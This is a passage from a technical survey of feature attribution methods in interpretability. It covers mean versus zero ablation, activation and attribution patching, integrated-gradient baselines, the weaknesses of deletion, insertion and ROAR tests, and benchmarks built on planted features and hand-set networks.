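With zero ablation, head 3 appears to drive the feature. With mean ablation, head 2 has the largest effect, and ablating it strengthens the feature. This is only one feature in one layer, but someone who had tried only zero ablation would have reported a mechanism that mean ablation doesn't support.

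A head may never output exactly zero in normal use, which is a reason to prefer mean ablation to zero ablation. However, mean ablation removes only what varies across the chosen texts, while zero ablation removes the head's whole output. The mean here came from the same artificial texts as the test, all of which contained a repeated word. If head 3 sent the same strong signal on every such text, the mean would preserve that signal and ablation would show no effect. Taking the mean over ordinary text would help to tell whether head 3 is irrelevant.

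Activation patching makes the comparison explicit by using an activation's value on a second prompt as the baseline. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of prompts such as "The parents" and "The parent", which the model should continue with "are" and "is". Replacing one neuron's value in a run on the first prompt with its value from the second measures how much that neuron contributes to predicting "are" rather than "is".

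However, the answer depends on the second prompt. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which different second prompts for the same task picked out different parts of a model. Its method avoids second prompts by looking for gradient patterns shared by several paraphrases of a prompt. On 12 tasks in two small models, the method ranked components about as well as methods based on swaps, or better. But the evaluation swaps in activations from altered prompts, so checking the ranking still requires choosing a second prompt.

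### Estimating swaps with gradients

Activation patching needs a separate run for every activation, and a large model has far too many. Attribution patching estimates all the swaps from one gradient computation. Let a be an activation on the prompt x, a′ its value on the second prompt, and M the output of interest, such as the logit for "are" minus the logit for "is". Then

$$M(x) - M(x;\,a\leftarrow a') \;\approx\; (a-a')\cdot\nabla_a M(x)$$

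The left side is the effect of the real swap, and the right side assumes that M changes linearly between the two values. Some researchers instead put the first prompt's value into a run on the second prompt and take the gradient there.

The estimate has the same weakness as the plain gradient at the input. If M behaves like the saturating model from earlier, with a = 2 and a′ = 0, the real swap lowers M by 1, but the estimate is 0. Estimating from the other prompt, where the gradient is 1, gives 2.

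The IG variant averages the gradient over m values between a′ and a:

$$(a-a')\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_a M\Big(x;\,a\leftarrow a'+\tfrac{k}{m}(a-a')\Big)$$

With enough steps, this gives 1 in the example. If only one activation moves and M changes continuously, the sum always approaches the effect of the real swap as the number of steps grows. Moving a whole layer at once takes less compute, but the scores then divide the layer's joint effect among its activations, so a single score may not match the effect of swapping that activation alone.

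A method called RelP, which needs only one gradient computation, can be a better approximation than the IG variant. Arora and colleagues compared the two on Llama 3.1 8B, using ten gradient computations for the IG variant, and RelP did better in almost every setting. RelP treats the nonlinear parts of the network as constants at their values on the actual prompt, which makes the model linear for the purpose of assigning credit. When they kept about 200 of RelP's top-ranked neurons and set the rest to their means, the model kept almost all of its preference for the right verb form.

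They also tried the case with no matching second prompt, using zero as the baseline for both methods. The test still set the removed neurons to their means rather than to zero, so it measured a different change from the one the scores estimated.

### The case for IG between layers

IG can also attribute an activation in one layer to those in an earlier layer. The argument for using it there starts from the fact that, in many parts of a network, we could describe the same activations equally well along rotated axes. Suppose one axis points straight from the baseline to the actual activations. All the other coordinates then equal their baseline values, so they should get no credit. IG gives them none because they never change along its straight path. A bent path makes them leave their baseline values and return, and it is possible to construct a network in which they get credit for this. If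 we add the requirement that such coordinates get no credit to the usual axioms, the straight path is the only one that satisfies them all, although this has been proved only in outline.

The argument is weaker for the neurons that Arora and colleagues study, because a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives the neurons' axes a special status.

It also leaves the baseline open, and choosing one raises a new difficulty because baselines in successive layers should agree with each other. Means can fail to do this. For example, an activation that is −1 on half of all texts and 1 on the other half has a mean of 0. A ReLU turns 0 into 0, but the mean of its output is 0.5. Scores from the first layer therefore explain a change from 0, while scores from the next layer explain a change from 0.5, so the two are inconsistent. Using zero as the baseline in every layer causes the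 same problem with functions such as the sigmoid, which turns 0 into 0.5.

Activations from a second prompt don't have this problem if they all come from the same run, because each layer's baseline is then exactly what the previous layer's baseline produces. This is a good reason to prefer them when a suitable second prompt exists.

Critics of the approach reject completeness, the requirement that scores add up to a fixed total. They see no reason to care about the gradient near an arbitrary baseline, and they argue that no sensible method can divide a nonlinear effect this way. Defenders reply that scores without a fixed total are hardly attributions. The critics have a point if the goal is to predict what happens when we remove one activation, since replacing that activation measures the effect directly. A fixed total matters more for judging how much of an effect the listed activations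 explain.

Researchers also disagree about whether ablation or IG takes less compute. Ablating a single activation takes one extra run, which is less compute than IG needs. For a layer with 10,000 activations and one output, ablation takes 10,000 runs, while IG with 20 steps takes only 20 gradient computations because each one covers every activation in the layer.

We can also learn little from a single text about which directions a network generally uses. By the rotation argument, the direction from the baseline to the text's activations gets all the credit, whatever the network does. Researchers therefore combine scores over many texts, but positive and negative scores can cancel in a plain average, as they did for the three flats. Squaring the scores, averaging them and taking the square root prevents this. Scores of 3 and −3 then give 3 instead of 0, but the result has no sign and no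 longer satisfies completeness.

### Gradient estimates in two robot models

Attribution patching is more reliable on some models than on others. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) tested it on GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They altered the instructions by using a synonym, using a more general word, reversing a direction such as "left", naming an absent object, or deleting the text. M was the error between the predicted movement and a recorded demonstration. They estimated the effect of swapping activations at each layer on 10,000 recorded moments, then carried out real swaps at some of the layers.

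| Model | Pearson correlation with real swaps | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |
| π0.5 without reversed directions | 0.097 | 0.251 |

For GR00T, the estimates put the layers in nearly the right order. The Pearson correlation is also high, but it would be just as high if every estimate were ten times too small, so it doesn't show that the sizes are right, as Wulff and Cangelosi take it to. For π0.5, none of the correlations is statistically significant. The estimates were worst for reversed directions, where in several layers they were close to zero or slightly positive while the real swap had a strong negative effect. Leaving those cases out improved the ranking a little but not the sizes.

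The researchers suspect that π0.5's response to a reversed direction has a threshold or saturates, as in the example where the gradient gave 0 or 2 for a true effect of 1. The IG variant might handle this better, but they tested only the single-gradient estimate. The two models also differ in many ways besides how language reaches the part that plans movements, so we can't tell from this result which design makes gradients reliable.

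The type of edit mattered as much as the method. In GR00T, naming an absent object had almost the same estimated effect as using a synonym, while reversing a direction had one of the largest estimated effects. Someone who changed only the objects might have concluded that the model largely ignores its instructions. Running real swaps at a few layers, separately for each kind of edit, is a useful check before relying on gradient estimates for a new model.

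## Why deletion tests cannot settle the choice

Researchers who want evidence that one baseline is better than another usually run a deletion test. They rank an input's features by attribution score, replace them with some other value starting from the highest-ranked, and record how the model's output changes. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from an input that contains only replacement values and restores the highest-ranked features first, so the output should rise quickly. Researchers usually summarize each test by the area under the output curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion. As Sarpong and Commey note, these tests require only the model, which makes them attractive when nobody knows the correct attributions.

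### A comparison on 1,000 photographs

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* ran deletion tests on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that Inception V4 classified correctly. One version of the test replaced the deleted pixels with a mean value, and another replaced them with the corresponding pixels from a blurred copy of the photograph.

Averaging over training images or over uniform noise beat most other baselines. The blurred baseline did as well as these two when pixels were deleted by blurring. The baseline and the deletion used the same blur width, so each deleted pixel took its baseline value. The article raises the possibility that uniform noise would benefit in the same way if deleted pixels were replaced with noise, but does not test it. It used 500 samples for every baseline, although averaged baselines converge more slowly.

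Deleting single pixels removes little information, because their neighbours have similar values. The article therefore also reports a test that deletes a whole box of pixels, centred on the heatmap's centre of mass. Heatmaps from all the baselines did about equally well, and only slightly better than a heatmap of random noise. This is probably because most photographs have their subject near the middle, which is also where the centre of mass of random noise falls. Deleting the box therefore tends to remove the subject even when the heatmap is meaningless.

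### The replacement value is itself a baseline

The result for blurring points to a general problem. A deletion test has to put something in place of the deleted features, so whoever runs it must choose a baseline. In a linear model, let wᵢ be the weight of feature i, rᵢ the replacement value in the test and x′ᵢ the baseline value for IG. Then

$$\text{fall in output} = w_i(x_i - r_i), \qquad \mathrm{IG}_i = w_i(x_i - x'_i)$$

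For a linear model, a feature's integrated gradients (IG) attribution equals the drop in the prediction when that feature is replaced with its baseline value. Suppose a model prices flats at €3,000 per square metre plus €40,000 per bedroom, and the average flat has 75 m² and two bedrooms. For a flat with 80 m² and three bedrooms, IG ranks area first with a zero baseline and bedrooms first with the mean as the baseline.

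| Feature deleted first | Fall in price with zero as replacement | Fall in price with the mean as replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Area (top-ranked with the zero baseline) | €240,000 | €15,000 |
| Bedrooms (top-ranked with the mean baseline) | €120,000 | €40,000 |

Each baseline wins the test that uses it as the replacement.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, extend this argument to other attribution methods. They prove that, for linear models, IG from a zero baseline and equivalent methods, such as gradient times input, get the best possible deletion score when the test replaces deleted features with zero. If the test instead adds random noise to the deleted features, the effect of a deletion depends only on the feature's weight, which is the plain gradient, so they conclude that the plain gradient is then the best method. This is true if the test measures the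 size of the change, but their noise is always positive, so deleting a feature with a positive weight raises the output on average instead of lowering it.

They also tested more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50 with 11 kinds of replacement. The deletion rankings changed a lot from one replacement to another, while the insertion rankings hardly changed. The stable insertion rankings offer limited reassurance, because an insertion test begins with an image made entirely of replacement values, and about 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images that were out of distribution for the network. A method can therefore score well by bringing the image into distribution in as few steps as possible. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, much as DiffID does, gave rankings that also depended on the replacement.

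Tests on language models have a similar bias. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) found that measuring the drop in output after removing the top-ranked parts of a text tends to favour methods that score each part by leaving it out. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains an attribution method directly on deletion and insertion scores. The method's high scores on those tests show that the training worked, but they aren't independent evidence that the heatmap is right.

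### Inputs the model has never seen

Deletion also creates off-distribution inputs. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches in photographs and ran ResNet-50 on them. The network often predicted "crossword puzzle", "maze" or "carton", apparently because of the pattern of black squares. They call this missingness bias. With a quarter of the image blacked out, most predictions had little to do with the original prediction, and predictions changed quickly even when they removed the least important patches first.

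They then checked whether a deletion test could tell good explanations from bad ones, using LIME, a method that switches patches on and off and fits a simple model to the outputs. For ResNet-50, they compared its own LIME explanations with those of a copy trained from a different random start, those of another kind of network, and random rankings. All four changed the predictions at about the same rate, so the deletion scores could not help choose between them. LIME itself blacks out patches, so the explanations may be at fault as well as the test.

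A vision transformer processes an image as a set of patches, so Jain and colleagues could leave patches out instead of blacking them out. On that network, the explanations generated for it did clearly better than the other three. Training ResNet-50 on images with half the patches blacked out had a similar effect.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that a model's output for a strange input depends on accidents of training. Suppose a model learns the sentiment of single words, and we delete a word by replacing it with a mask token that never appeared in the training data. Every explanation then depends on the output for the mask, about which the model learned nothing from the data. Training again from a different random start could change that output and all the scores with it. Hase,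 Xie and Bansal think the usual objection to strange inputs, that we can't tell whether the output fell because information was lost or because the input was odd, is too weak. For a given trained model, they reply, there is no ambiguity, since the output changed because the features changed.

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of deleting words from the inputs of the language models BERT and RoBERTa. Using a mask token, or blocking the model's attention to the deleted words, reduced accuracy least. On one dataset, BERT's accuracy was up to 10 points lower when embeddings were replaced with zeros than when the mask token was used. They then trained models on both ordinary texts and copies with most of the words deleted. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average, and the choice of replacement then hardly mattered.

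Training on deleted text also changed the test results. One test keeps only the top-ranked words and measures how much confidence the model loses. On a dataset of sentence pairs, ordinary models lost 43.8 points with IG, the worst of eight methods, and 20.0 with the next worst. Models trained on deleted text lost 32.9 points with IG and between 27.1 and 34.0 with four other methods. Most of IG's apparent disadvantage therefore came from how the ordinary models handled incomplete text.

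A softer version of the test keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that methods with higher average scores keep more words. If two methods rank the words identically but their scores average 0.6 and 0.3, the first keeps twice as many words as the second. Huang and Chan rescale the scores so that every method keeps the same number of words on average.

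### Retraining after deletion

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a different remedy called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They delete the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The new network was trained on images altered in the same way, so a fall in accuracy is better evidence that the deleted pixels carried information.

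Retraining makes a large difference to accuracy after pixels are deleted. ResNet-50 classified 76.7 per cent of ImageNet test photographs correctly. Replacing a random 90 per cent of the pixels with the mean colour reduced its accuracy to 0.5 per cent, but a network retrained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5 per cent. The altered images still contained most of the information, but the original network couldn't use it.

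IG with a black baseline and plain gradients both did worse on ROAR than random rankings. This may reflect the shape of the deleted area more than the quality of the attributions. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) deleted a random half of the pixels in bird photographs and retrained. Accuracy was 71 per cent when the deleted pixels were scattered and 28 per cent when they formed a single rectangle, although neither choice used any information about the model. Blurring finished heatmaps also adds no information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. A baseline that produces smoother heatmaps is therefore likely to do well on ROAR even if its attributions are no more accurate.

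*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) notes that ROAR measures which features matter to accuracy over a whole dataset, rather than to one prediction. Like the retraining in the particle-physics study, ROAR also shows what a new model can use, rather than what the original one used. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes how a redundant, correlated feature exposes this difference. In the earlier loan example, exactly the homeowners pay property tax, and the model uses only home ownership, so a correct attribution ranks home ownership first. If we delete that column and retrain, the new model gets the same information from the tax column and is just as accurate, so ROAR counts the correct attribution as a failure. An attribution that ranked both columns at the top would score better once both were deleted, even though the original model never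 used the tax column.

Hooker and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend deleting features in stages, because accuracy should drop sharply when the last copy of the information is deleted. Staged deletion can show that features are redundant, but not which of them the original model used.

### Replacing words with fluent text

For text, a test can avoid strange inputs by replacing deleted words with plausible ones. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) do this for Gemma-2b, a small autoregressive language model, on tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive. They mask the 10 per cent of tokens that an attribution method ranks highest, and a second language model, the editor, fills the gaps with text intended to change Gemma's answer to its second choice. If the answer stays the same, they mask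 another 10 per cent, up to half the text. They rate as best the attribution method that needs the fewest masked tokens to change the answer.

A text counted as off-distribution if Gemma assigned it a lower probability than 99 per cent of the original texts. For a version of Gemma trained to follow instructions, at least 93 per cent of film reviews with mask tokens were off-distribution, compared with 20 to 81 per cent of those with words erased, depending on the attribution method, and 1 to 11 per cent of those with fluent replacements. For a version fine-tuned on the reviews, the figure was below 3 per cent with every kind of replacement, probably because fine-tuning had made the model less sensitive to unnatural text.

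The rankings of attribution methods followed the same pattern. For the fine-tuned model, the rankings were similar for all the replacements. For the instruction-following model, they agreed well across three editors, but correlations were low for masking, erasing and the other crude replacements. Someone testing an off-the-shelf model could therefore find that a different method ranks first just by switching from erased words to mask tokens.

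IG did about as badly as chance. On film reviews, with the fine-tuned model and one of the editors, it needed an average of 45.7 per cent of the tokens masked, compared with 44.6 per cent for a random order and 33.5 per cent for a ranking by gradient size. But the researchers ran IG from a zero baseline with only five steps, so the scores may not have converged, and this result is weak evidence about the baseline.

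Realistic replacements can also restore the information that a test is meant to remove. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow in the background. If a correct attribution ranks the snow first, the test deletes it, but an image generator fills the gap with more snow because that fits the rest of the picture. The output barely changes, so the correct attribution looks wrong. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's editor is less prone to this because it is meant to change the classifier's answer, though they warn that it may exploit a shortcut in the classifier to do so.

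### Judging heatmaps by eye

Choosing the baseline whose heatmap best picks out the object is no safer. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows this with an altered version of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. In the altered images, the brightness of the top left corner reveals the digit, from black for 0 to white for 9. A network trained on these images classified more than 99 per cent of them correctly. Expected gradients highlighted the corner, and removing the corner patch from the test images confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. An edge detector, which uses no information about the network, outlined the digit, and most people would find that outline more convincing.

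The same images show how a deletion test can miss a feature that the baseline also misses. In a picture of the digit 0, the corner is already black, so IG with a black baseline gives it a score of zero. A test that deletes pixels by painting them black doesn't change the corner either, so it can't reveal the mistake. Painting the corner white would reveal it, but we know to try that only because someone planted the corner feature in the data.

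### What deletion tests can still show

A deletion test is informative when the replacement is a change the user cares about, such as changing a rejected loan applicant's worst feature values to average ones. The user's question then determines both the replacement and the baseline, so the test can fairly compare other choices, such as IG against Shapley values or a straight path against a bent one.

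A deletion test can also expose failures. If the replacement matches the baseline and the model was trained to handle missing features, but the ranking still does no better than chance, something is probably wrong, and the number of steps is a good first thing to check. If one baseline scores best under several very different replacements, its advantage is unlikely to come from resembling one of them, although smoother heatmaps could still explain it.

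Like DiffID, deletion curves depend only on the order of the scores. To check whether a feature's score of 0.3 is the right size, we have to change that feature alone and measure the edit effect.

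## Ground truth from planted features and hand-built models

A planted feature, such as the telltale corner in the altered digits, is added to the training data so that a model must use it to reach a given accuracy. This can be hard to ensure. The altered digits kept their ordinary shapes, so a network could have classified them without using the corner.

### Making the original content insufficient

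Before training starts, *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) removes the alternative to relying on the planted feature. Its running example plants a watermark in X-rays labelled for cancer. The procedure has five steps.

1. Reassign the labels at random. Each image keeps its label with probability r and otherwise gets the opposite one.
2. Change the images to match the new labels, for example by putting a watermark on every image that is now positive.
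3. Record the region that these changes can touch.
4. Train a network on the altered data and measure its accuracy on test images altered in the same way.
5. Compare that accuracy with the most a network could achieve without the planted change.

The last step relies on a simple bound. After the labels have been reassigned, even a perfect radiologist who ignores the watermark can expect an accuracy of at most

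$$p^* = \max(r,\,1-r)$$

If r is 0.8, for example, the medical content predicts the new label at most 80 per cent of the time. A network with an accuracy of 95 per cent must be using the watermark, unless it was lucky. For a test set of N images and a measured accuracy of p, the probability of such luck is at most

$$\sum_{n=\lfloor pN\rfloor}^{N}\binom{N}{n}(p^*)^n(1-p^*)^{N-n}$$

If accuracy can be at most 0.8, the probability of getting at least 190 of 200 answers right is about one in a billion. Setting r to 0.5 makes the new labels coin flips, so the original content is useless for predicting them.

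The region recorded as ground truth has to include places where a change is missing. Suppose positive images have a watermark along the top edge and negative images have one along the bottom. A network can recognise a negative image by its bare top edge, so attribution there is correct even though nobody altered those pixels in that image. Zhou and colleagues therefore include both edges in the recorded region for every image.

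The bound shows that the network uses the region, but not which pixels it uses inside it, such as the letters or the digits of a watermark. The bound also concerns the predicted class, whereas attributions divide a score among features. Suppose a network's score is 4 × mark + beak, where the mark is 1 or −1 and the beak feature lies between −1 and 1. The mark always decides the sign, so every prediction is correct. Yet with a baseline of zero, the beak can correctly receive up to a fifth of the credit.

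### What the tests on birds and beer found

Zhou and colleagues trained networks to tell apart pairs of similar bird species. They used five planted changes: blurring the edges of the photograph, darkening its centre, shifting the colours in a stripe, adding noise to a stripe, and adding a watermark. Only images with the positive label were changed, and r was 0.5. They scored each heatmap by the share of absolute attribution that fell on the planted region F:

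$$\mathrm{Attr\%}(F)=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D}|s_i|}$$

Here sᵢ is the score of pixel i, and D is the number of pixels. Of 100 networks, 70 reached an accuracy above 95 per cent, so nearly all the attribution should have fallen on the region. None of the five methods achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69 per cent when the region covered 40 per cent of the image. The others were plain gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME and GradCAM, which makes coarse heatmaps from a network's last convolutional layer. The methods often detected a watermark better than the lack of one, so they could mislead someone who wants to know why a prediction was negative.

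Part of the shortfall may come from Attr% itself, which uses the absolute value of each pixel's attribution. Suppose a watermark covers 1,000 of an image's 50,000 pixels and each of them has an attribution of 0.008, for a total of 8. The other 49,000 pixels have attributions of 0.0002 or −0.0002 in equal numbers, so they add up to zero. The watermark accounts for the entire net attribution, but its Attr% is only 8 / (8 + 9.8), or 45 per cent. Adding up the attributions within each region before taking absolute values would separate noise that cancels out from real mistakes.

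When r is above 0.5, the original content also helps the network predict the label, so the watermark shouldn't get all the credit. Zhou and colleagues estimated its fair share with a Shapley calculation in which the planted region and the rest of the image are the two players and accuracy is the value to be shared. For a perfect network, the region should get at least 1.5 − r of the credit, or 70 per cent when r is 0.8. SHAP's attribution to the watermark fell as r rose, as expected, but its attribution to the other planted changes did not. This test is looser than the one at r = 0.5 because it divides accuracy over a whole dataset rather than the output for one image.

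For text, they gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. A network with an attention mechanism, which assigns a weight to each word, classified more than 97 per cent of the reviews correctly. The articles received only 8.6 per cent of the attention, barely more than their 7.9 per cent share of the words, although some people read attention weights as attributions. Another kind of model first selects a few words and then classifies the review from those alone. It usually selected the right articles, but when only the articles in one half of a review were informative, it sometimes selected uninformative ones from the other half.

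Zhou and colleagues ran SHAP in a gradient-based version similar to expected gradients and always used the whole test set as the baseline distribution, so their tests don't compare baselines. Their procedure would suit such a comparison, though. Before explaining a real model, they recommend training one that has to use a known feature and checking that the planned method finds it.

### Objects on scenes and shapes on crowded pages

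A weaker kind of ground truth, which is easier to obtain, establishes only that a feature matters more to one model than to another. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) built a dataset called BAM by pasting ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, onto ten kinds of scene. Every object appears equally often in every scene. Yang and Kim trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene.

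| Network | Object on scene | Object on grey | Scene alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the object | 91.1% | 93.1% | 9.7% |
| Names the scene | 94.0% | 9.8% | 95.5% |

Guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy, so the object network relies on the object and the scene network on the scene, and each does slightly better when the other part is removed. An attribution method should therefore assign more importance to the dog in the object network than in the scene network.

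Yang and Kim also varied a dog's importance in steps. Removing the dog from test images of bamboo forests reduced accuracy from 97 to 78 per cent when only bamboo forests had dogs in training, but only from 95 to 93 per cent when all ten kinds of scene had them. GradCAM's attribution to the dog closely followed this decline in importance, while the attributions from IG and most other methods changed much less.

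In another test, they adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until adding it hardly changed the network's output. IG still highlighted the dog, which they count as a false positive. But their heatmaps keep only positive scores, so a dog whose positive scores total +5 and negative scores total −5 looks important even though it adds nothing to the output. IG also compares the dog with the baseline image rather than with the part of the scene it covers. If the baseline were the photograph without the dog, only the dog's pixels would change, and by completeness their scores would sum to almost zero.

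Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, use simpler objects. They place circles, squares and triangles, each filled or hollow, on busy pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes share the same backgrounds, so a network cannot identify the class from the background, and the test images use new backgrounds. Because their networks reach about 99 per cent accuracy, the researchers consider it reasonable to treat the shape's pixels as the correct attribution. They then use these known answers to judge other evaluation scores. Average Drop, a popular score that measures how much confidence a network loses when it is given only the highlighted area, had the weakest correlation with the known answers.

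The design rules out the background as a clue, but the network may still use only part of the shape. Three corners, for example, are enough to recognise a triangle. A hollow square differs from a filled one because the background shows through the middle, so those background pixels are informative. With an answer key that covers only the outline, we would wrongly count it as an error when a method attributes importance to them, just as an answer key for watermarks would be wrong if it left out the bare edge.

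### When the model learns another route

Suppose the target always equals feature x₁, and another feature, x₄, is an exact copy of x₁ in the training data. A model that uses x₄ and ignores x₁ is then just as accurate as one that uses x₁ alone, and so are a model that averages the two and one that takes the larger. Someone who knows how the target was made would still say that x₁ deserves all the credit. The table shows the models' outputs for an input where both features are 2.

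| What the model computes | Original output | x₁ set to 0 | x₄ set to 0 | x₁ = 2, x₄ = −1 | x₁ = −1, x₄ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| x₄ | 2 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Average of x₁ and x₄ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Larger of x₁ and x₄ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

For the second model, the correct attribution gives everything to x₄, and a benchmark that expects x₁ would mark it wrong.

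The first check is to remove the planted feature at test time, as in the third column. If the output stays the same, the model may have another way to produce it, but this isn't conclusive, because removing either feature from the last model has no effect even though it uses both. The second check is to give the two copies different values, for example by shuffling x₄ among the test rows. The last two columns then distinguish all four models. Each value is ordinary on its own, but the combination never occurred in training, so the check is most reliable when the output clearly follows one feature.

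The third check is to retrain with different random seeds. If some of the resulting networks use x₁ and others x₄, no single set of correct attributions applies to all of them. Agreement between seeds is weaker evidence than disagreement, since every network may use the same unintended features. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark for tabular data with the training mean as its baseline, repeats its experiments with four seeds. Its correct answers come from the formula that generated the labels rather than from the trained networks, which classified only about 92, 85 and 84 per cent of test cases correctly on its three datasets. The repeats therefore measure how much the results vary without showing which features each network used.

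Trained networks can use features other than the ones a benchmark treats as correct. Zhou and colleagues examined an earlier benchmark in which dogs and birds always appeared with matching backgrounds. Its creators held that a correct attribution should highlight only the background, but a network trained on those images was accurate with either the background alone or the animal alone.

In a more extreme example, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on two images, each with a large object in the centre and a small one near the edge. The network classified both images correctly. When they split the images, it still classified both small objects correctly but only one of the two large ones, which is no better than guessing. Perfect accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a network uses every planted feature, though two images are far too few to show how often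 this happens.

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) avoids the problem with a test called DiFull, which establishes only which features can possibly have influenced an output. A method fails if it credits any other feature, but the test doesn't determine how to divide credit among the features that could have influenced the output.

### Setting the weights by hand

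Zhang and colleagues set every weight in the network by hand instead of training it, so they know what it computes. Their main network finds the most common colour in an image. Each image has a dark grey background with the colour value (20, 20, 20) and four patches, each speckled with its own colour.

The network first detects colours with a chain of ReLUs. For a whole number x, the following function equals 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise:

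$$I_{>i}(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

Subtracting the result for "greater than 5" from the result for "greater than 4" gives 1 only when x is exactly 5. A colour detector combines three such tests, one each for the red, green and blue values, and outputs 1 only if all three pass. Later layers count the pixels of each colour, and a softmax turns the counts into probabilities. Pixels of the colour with the highest count therefore have a true attribution of 1, pixels of the other three colours have −1, and background pixels have 0.

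Zhang and colleagues also gave the network extra channels that respond to any colour other than the background and patch colours. These channels feed into the later layers through random connections, to imitate trained networks' unpredictable reactions to unfamiliar inputs. Black activates these channels, even though it looks almost the same as the dark grey background.

IG was tested with two baselines, a black image (0, 0, 0) and a plain image in the true background colour (20, 20, 20). To pass, a method needed an F1 score of at least 0.5. F1 combines the share of attribution that lands on relevant pixels with how much of the true attribution the heatmap recovers. IG passed with the true background colour but failed with black, where it gave background pixels random positive and negative scores. Occlusion, which covers small squares of the image and records the change in output, also passed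 only with the true background colour.

This is direct evidence that a baseline can look harmless and still ruin an attribution. But part of IG's success is automatic, because background pixels match the true baseline and score zero, as healthy pixels do with a perfect counterfactual. All the attribution therefore goes to relevant pixels, and IG is tested only on whether it recovers their scores.

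Using the true baseline doesn't solve the problem with the path either. Halfway from the background to an orange of (255, 127, 0), a pixel has the colour (137.5, 73.5, 10), which the network doesn't recognise, so the extra channels respond. The orange detector responds only in the last 1/362 of the path, because the pixel's three colour values must differ from the target by no more than one unit in total. Evenly spaced IG steps can easily skip such a narrow stretch. Trained networks seldom have such sharp detectors.

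The same network provides a check on deletion and insertion tests, since the right ranking of methods is known. Across eight methods, the rank correlation between insertion scores and scores against the true attributions was 0.02 with the extra channels and 0.42 without them. For deletion, it was 0.47 with them and 0.61 without. Unfamiliar inputs therefore distorted the tests even though the relevant pixels were the same.

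A second network counts the white pixels in a black-and-white image and outputs the remainder after dividing by 30, so 100 white pixels give 10. Black is the true background, and IG found the relevant pixels almost perfectly in nearly all images. It can fail when the count is an exact multiple of 30. With 90 white pixels, the output is 0, the same as for a black image, so the IG scores must add up to zero. Since the network treats all white pixels alike, each scores 0, even though removing any one would change the output from 0 to 29. As with the saturating model, someone still has to decide whether the attribution should describe the difference from a black image or the effect of removing one pixel.

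### Unit tests for attribution methods

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, apply the same idea to a collection of small tests, modelled on the unit tests programmers use to check one function at a time. Each tabular test pairs a dataset with a hand-built network that shows one kind of behaviour. For example, one network computes a weighted sum, and another has features that cancel others. For comparison, they also trained an ordinary network on each dataset, with five random starts. The table gives the mean squared error of the attributions against the expected answers, so lower is better.

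| Test | IG, hand-built | IG, trained | Shapley sampling, hand-built | Shapley sampling, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Cancelling features | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| Interacting features | 0.000 | 0.084 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| Zeros that matter | 0.000 | 0.345 | 0.000 | 0.218 |
| Logical AND | 0.000 | 0.044 | 0.010 | 0.045 |
| Logical OR | 0.000 | 0.034 | 0.010 | 0.034 |

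Errors are usually higher for the trained networks. That doesn't necessarily mean the methods work worse on them, because those networks only approximate the formulas behind the expected answers.

Even with hand-set weights, the expected answers depend on further choices. Suppose a medical model outputs ReLU(x − 10c), where x is a temperature signal and c is 1 if the patient has taken a drug that makes it uninformative. For x = 3 and c = 1, the output is 0, the same as at the zero baseline. Lee and colleagues would credit the temperature with +3 and the drug with −3, because they add the temperature first and the drug second. Shapley values average over both orders and give +1.5 and −1.5. IG gives 0 to both, since the output is 0 all along the straight path. Each pair of attributions sums to zero, but only the first matches the benchmark's expected answer.

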